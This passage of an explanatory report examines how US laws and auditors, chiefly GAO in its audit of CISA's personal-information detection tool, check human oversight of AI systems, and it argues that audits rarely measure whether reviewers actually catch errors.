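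Another order, of 23 July 2025, uses "bias" in a different sense. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must be truth-seeking, which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into a model's answers. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, of December 2025, directed agencies to put these principles into contracts and to obtain documents from vendors about how their models work and how users can report problems.

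Supporters believe the rules protect the public from slanted answers. Critics object that officials will have to decide what counts as neutral, and that vendors may adjust their models to please whoever holds office.

GAO uses "bias" more broadly, to include inequities and other social harms that result from a system. It works for Congress, so the president's orders do not change its framework. Neither order forbids agencies to compare error rates by group, so an agency can still do this to check a system's accuracy and find violations of civil rights law. But agencies now face less outside pressure to make these comparisons, and their staff may worry about how others will see the work.

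The benefits agency corrected its model by changing how it used varying incomes. This correction treats every applicant by the same rule, so both sides of the argument could accept it. Giving Group B its own cut-off would treat people differently because of their group, which was legally risky even before 2025. The procurement rules would not apply to this model because it does not generate text, but they would apply if a federal agency bought a language model to write its letters.

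### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

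The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, making the comparison by sex, by racial or ethnic group, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, a high score counts as being selected. An employer whose tool selected women half as often as men would have to publish that figure. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the tool under that law, though other discrimination laws might prohibit this.

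The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly: the tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters use enough discretion to put the tool outside the law, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

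This makes it hard to tell why an employer has posted no audit results or notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others might have been breaking the law, using no such tool, or relying on the exemption.

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

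The 17 violations are only potential, but a few borderline judgements can't explain so large a difference. Relying on complaints also suited this law poorly, because a rejected candidate seldom knows that software played a part in the decision, particularly if the employer has broken the law by not telling them.

### Presence or proof

The evidence on reviewers shows that they can miss most errors. Laws and government rules that require human oversight differ in how far they address this problem.

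| Rule | Must a person take part in each decision? | Must the organisation show that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, except to confirm remote biometric matches | Oversight must be effective, but the articles set no test of reviewers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not if an exception applies | It must show real influence to count as human involvement, but not accuracy |
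| M-25-21 | No, but affected people should be able to get a human review where appropriate | It must test and monitor the AI and assess its operators, but need not measure the errors they catch |
| Local Law 144 | No | No, the audit measures the tool's results, not the recruiters' |

All of these rules require more than a human's presence, but none explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many of a system's errors its reviewers catch. Lawmakers could reasonably avoid setting one required figure, because catching half of all wrong flags might be useful in a benefits office but disastrous in a cancer clinic. A law could instead require organisations to test their reviewers with seeded cases and publish the results for both errors and correct outputs.

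A regulator could reasonably ask a provider or deployer for evidence that people can oversee a system "effectively" under the AI Act, which leaves more room for such requests than the other laws and rules do. The standards and guidelines still to come will largely determine whether regulators ask for test results or accept a job description and a training certificate.

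## How auditors check oversight, and what GAO found at Homeland Security

An auditor can accept an agency's written procedures as evidence of oversight, or ask for proof that its overseers catch errors. GAO has published both its audit method and the results of applying it to an AI tool already in use, so outsiders can see what such an audit finds and misses.

### Questions, documents and interviews

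For each practice in its framework, GAO gives auditors a list of questions. It also has them collect documents, review them against the practice, and interview people who know the system.

For practice 3.9, on human supervision, auditors ask how the organisation chose the degree of human involvement in automated decisions, what procedures it has for supervising the system, and how far it has followed them. They collect documents including those procedures, test plans, descriptions of users' experience, and assessments of how the workload is divided between people and the system.

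A workload assessment can show that staff lack the time to follow a procedure. If the number of flags doubled while the benefits agency's manual still required a 39-minute investigation of each one, an auditor could tell from the figures alone that staff were either cutting investigations short or building up a backlog.

Auditors also assess whether the system gives people accurate and interpretable information. A correct score of 0.71 with no reason given is accurate but hard for a caseworker to interpret. At the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, a fault gave staff scores that were easy to read but wrong. An auditor could check for both problems by recalculating a few of the displayed scores and asking caseworkers what a flag means.

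GAO suggests interviewing developers, user experience designers, programme managers and test users to establish whether the degree of human involvement is appropriate. Auditors should also interview the caseworkers who use the system every day, since they know whether clearing a flag takes one click or a written report.

GAO's procedures for checking people are weaker than those for checking models. Practice 3.3, on the performance of a system's components, tells auditors to run test cases through the models and calculate measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Practice 3.9 includes no such test of reviewers. Auditors do check whether the organisation compared its test results with its goals, so they would see the reviewers' error rates if the organisation had measured them. But an organisation that never did so can still satisfy the practice.

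### A tool that looks for personal information

In February 2024 GAO published an audit of a tool at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA runs a service that companies, US agencies and foreign governments use to exchange details of cyber threats. Their submissions sometimes contain personal information. A report of a phishing email, for example, might need to include the attacker's address but not the victim's name. The tool, Automated PII Detection, flags possible personal information, and an analyst removes whatever is not directly related to the threat.

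At first, staff checked every submission in which the tool had found potential personal information. The volume of data made this unsustainable, so CISA changed the rules to send staff only submissions that contained several types of personal information. For example, an analyst would review a submission with a name and an identification number, but not one with only a name.

GAO selected 11 of the 31 practices in its framework and rated each on a five-level scale. An agency has "fully" implemented a practice if it shows that it fully or largely addressed the key considerations, most of which are questions from the framework. The lower ratings are "mostly", "partially" (it addressed at least some considerations), "minimally" (at least one) and "not implemented".

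| Practice | Rating | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Clear goals | Mostly | CISA aimed to share threats quickly and protect privacy, but did not measure speed |
| 1.2 Roles | Partially | A general project process did not say who was responsible for this tool |
| 1.5 Stakeholders | Fully | CISA consulted other departments, companies and civil liberties groups |
| 1.7 Specifications | Fully | CISA documented the technical requirements and how they served its goals |
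| 1.8 Compliance | Fully | CISA identified the relevant privacy laws and reviewed changes against them |
| 2.1 Data sources | Not implemented | CISA had no record of the data used to develop the tool |
| 2.2 Data reliability | Not implemented | Officials knew of no assessment of those data |
| 3.1 Component documentation | Mostly | CISA compared several products before choosing one, but did not document how it optimised the tool |
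| 3.5 System documentation | Minimally | CISA did not document how it tested performance before release |
| 3.9 Human supervision | Fully | CISA had written procedures for analysts' reviews |
| 4.1 Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan for the wider service did not cover this tool |

The data records were missing because CISA keeps records for three years and had developed the tool earlier than that. The staff involved had also left. Officials thought the developers might have used made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, but could not confirm it.

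CISA also gave the auditors little evidence of testing. Of the five test reports it provided, only two concerned the tool. One covered the human review function rather than the detection of personal information. The other covered the tool's performance, but CISA ran those tests after it put the 2018 version into use.

GAO chose practices suited to the early stages of adopting AI, although the tool dated from 2015. It assessed only two of the eight practices that relate most directly to oversight after release: human supervision and the monitoring plan. It left out practice 3.8, on bias, so the audit could not show whether the tool missed some kinds of names more often than others.

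### Why human supervision passed

CISA earned the top rating for human supervision because it had considered how much people should be involved and had written standard operating procedures for analysts. It also had policies to ensure that analysts followed the procedures and the privacy rules. GAO reported no figure for how much personal information the analysts missed, or how often they removed details that recipients needed.

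The rating also does not reflect how much the rule change narrowed human review. Suppose 1,000 submissions contain personal information that CISA should remove, 700 with one type and 300 with several. Analysts who catch 90% of what they see would have corrected 900 under the old rule. Under the new rule, they would see only the 300 with several types and correct 270. Unless CISA had some other check, the 700 with one type would go out uncorrected. The analysts would follow their procedures equally well under both rules.

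CISA may still have been right to change the rule. Checking everything would have delayed warnings about attacks, and the agency documented that changes to its screening rules had reduced false positives. But CISA had no metric for timeliness, so it could not show how much time it had saved, and GAO did not report how much personal information got through screening as a result. Both figures are needed to judge whether faster warnings justified the privacy risk.

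Because GAO rates each practice separately, CISA could pass on human supervision even though the monitoring plan did not cover the tool and roles were unclear. Those gaps matter to supervision. For instance, if analysts kept seeing the tool make the same mistake, they would need to know who was responsible for fixing it. A reader who saw only the rating for practice 3.9 would think CISA's oversight was better than it was.

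The benefits agency could pass an audit in the same way. Its caseworkers might open every file, complete every step in the manual and record a reason for every decision, yet be unable to tell wrong flags from right ones. An auditor would discover this only by checking results.

Doing so need not take long. The auditor could ask CISA to mix some seeded cases into the analysts' real work, using the made-up personal information it already uses to test the tool. The auditor could also take a random sample of 300 submissions that CISA had already sent out. If a careful check found no unnecessary personal information in any of them, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1%. The sample would cover submissions that analysts never saw as well as those they had reviewed.

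### Eight recommendations, all closed

GAO made eight recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. By January 2025 GAO had closed every one as implemented.

| Recommendation | What DHS or CISA did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify that the department's list of AI uses is accurate | Made a manager in each part of DHS responsible for accuracy, with a central review | October 2024 |
| 2. Measure progress towards all the tool's goals | Began tracking detections, false detections and the time from detection to sharing, on a dashboard that analysts check monthly | September 2024 |
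| 3. Define roles and responsibilities | Wrote a document that sets them out, including privacy reviews twice a year | January 2025 |
| 4. Document the sources of the data used to develop the tool | Described how data reach the tool from outside partners | January 2025 |
| 5. Assess the reliability of the data | Reported on data quality and accuracy, and tested the tool on varied formats of names and numbers | January 2025 |
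| 6. Document how it optimises the tool | Wrote standard procedures | December 2024 |
| 7. Document performance tests, limitations and corrections | Wrote test procedures, which include steps for resolving failures | October 2024 |
| 8. Set procedures and frequencies for monitoring the tool | Wrote a monitoring plan with manual and automatic tests | December 2024 |

GAO made its first recommendation because DHS had listed two cybersecurity tools as AI, and CISA staff told the auditors in July 2023 that one of them was not. DHS had relied on its component agencies to describe their systems correctly, and the tool was still on the public list that November.

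Some of these changes go beyond documentation, since CISA can now see whether false detections are rising and whether human review is delaying warnings. The response to the fourth recommendation is less convincing, because GAO's summary describes the data that partners send to the tool but does not mention the development data whose origins CISA could not establish.

The measures GAO lists do not include the share of errors that analysts catch. In its new test procedures, CISA names the tool's reliance on human review as a limitation, with good reason. But GAO's audit found nothing to correct under human supervision, so no recommendation required CISA to find out how serious the limitation was.

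### What documents are good for

Auditing documents is still useful. GAO learned from CISA's own records that analysts had once reviewed every submission with potential personal information and no longer did. If CISA had changed the rule without writing it down, an outsider might have assumed that the analysts still reviewed them all. Auditors can also compare an analyst's conduct with written procedures, which make it harder for managers to blame an analyst for following instructions.

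Without records of the lost development data, nobody could establish what the tool had learned from once the staff had left, however willing CISA was to help. GAO raised a similar concern about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which was using AI to choose tax returns to audit. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, incomplete documentation could make it harder for the IRS to retain what its staff knew and to apply the models consistently.

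Auditors can also ask for results. In a 2025 audit, TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, recommended that the IRS use the results of tax examinations in monitoring and refining its AI models for classifying and selecting returns. An auditor could check people's decisions in the same way, for example by comparing caseworkers' decisions to clear or uphold a flag with what a full investigation later found.

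### Overseeing AI that an agency has bought

Records are harder to obtain when a vendor owns the system. In its April 2026 report on AI purchases, GAO found that officials at all five agencies it examined had trouble deciding how to test and evaluate AI before and after awarding a contract. NIST officials said well-defined universal tests did not yet exist because AI services vary so much. All five agencies also had limited access to specialists such as data scientists, and some officials wanted these specialists' help in setting metrics and judging vendors' performance.

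Contracts can rule out some monitoring from the start. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster risks. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which limited the terms it could add. Officials told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA staff could still read the drafts it produced.

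FEMA also used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff found that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. In almost the reverse of the CISA case, they noticed the errors and told the vendor, but did not document what they had said. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO warned that colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might not learn of the problem. DHS reported in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

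In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired an AI system for suicide prevention after deciding that it did not improve on existing systems enough to justify its cost. GAO asks for this kind of decision under practice 4.4. But officials recorded no lessons from it, although the department had several other AI projects for the same purpose.

Some programmes did better. Early contracts for Maven, a military system that analyses images and video, lacked clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to account. They added metrics and performance requirements to later contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, runs the same set of tests on leading language models over time, partly to judge whether new versions are worth their higher prices.

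The White House budget office advises agencies to run independent evaluations on data that resemble real use and that the vendor cannot see. An agency's contract needs to give it the right to run them. GAO recommended that four departments and agencies require their staff to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared library, and all four agreed. The recommendations would help agencies avoid repeating mistakes, but each agency would still have to negotiate the terms and find people to run the tests.

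### How well the framework holds up

The framework's main strength is that it pairs each practice with questions and evidence. An agency can see in advance what an auditor will look for, and an auditor who is not a data scientist has somewhere to start. Because the framework also covers more than the model, GAO found unclear roles and missing records at CISA that a test of the software would not have revealed.

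Agencies do not have to adopt the framework, and GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. DHS acted on all of GAO's recommendations within a year, but other agencies have been slower. In *Veterans Affairs*, Harris (2025) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the VA had still not carried out a December 2023 recommendation to complete and correct its list of AI uses. The number of uses it reported had meanwhile risen from 40 to 229. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the Defense Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

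An agency also needs staff to carry out its procedures. GAO found in March 2026 that staff cuts had left the IRS with too few skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. When GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, but the answers illustrate why auditors should talk to people as well as read plans.

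The lack of numerical thresholds is harder to judge. No single threshold would suit every system. But without any thresholds, a rating of "fully implemented" depends on whether the auditor judges that an agency has addressed a set of questions, and an agency can address a question with a poor answer. GAO could stay flexible and still require each agency to set its own threshold for reviewers, explain it and report the result.

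GAO also states that the framework contains no specific criteria for assessing cybersecurity or privacy risks, yet it applied the framework to a privacy tool in a CISA cybersecurity service. Although the auditors also drew on other federal guidance, their ratings reflect how CISA managed the tool more than how well the tool protected anyone's privacy.

The framework also predates today's language models, but Harris recommended it to agencies that are adopting generative AI. Much of it still applies, including the workload assessments, though other procedures need adapting. To check whether a language model's results are reproducible, auditors would have to run each test case several times and decide how much variation is acceptable. With an AI agent, they would also need to examine whole sequences of actions.

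### GAO's plans for its own AI

GAO now has to oversee its own AI. In March 2026 it listed ten uses, five of them operational, including tools that sort public comments and find laws that require a GAO audit. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, GAO promises to hold itself to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits.

Under the strategy, a person must review AI-generated content before GAO uses it in an audit. The content must rest on sources that staff can verify, and GAO must disclose it. The strategy includes no measure of how many errors the reviewers catch, a gap GAO also left at CISA.

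GAO says it will "consider suspending or terminating" AI that misses its thresholds for cost, schedule or performance. An internal AI council has not yet set those thresholds, although some of the tools are already in use. The word "consider" also lets managers keep a failing tool. The benefits agency's plan is stricter because it specifies the figure, who must act and what they must do.

GAO rates the progress of its own programme in five areas as foundational, developing or advanced. It rates governance, the choice of uses, staff skills and monitoring as "developing", and data and infrastructure as "foundational", meaning exploratory and at an early stage. The strategy does not report the measurements behind these ratings, but GAO plans to develop metrics for all five areas before it updates the strategy in 2027.
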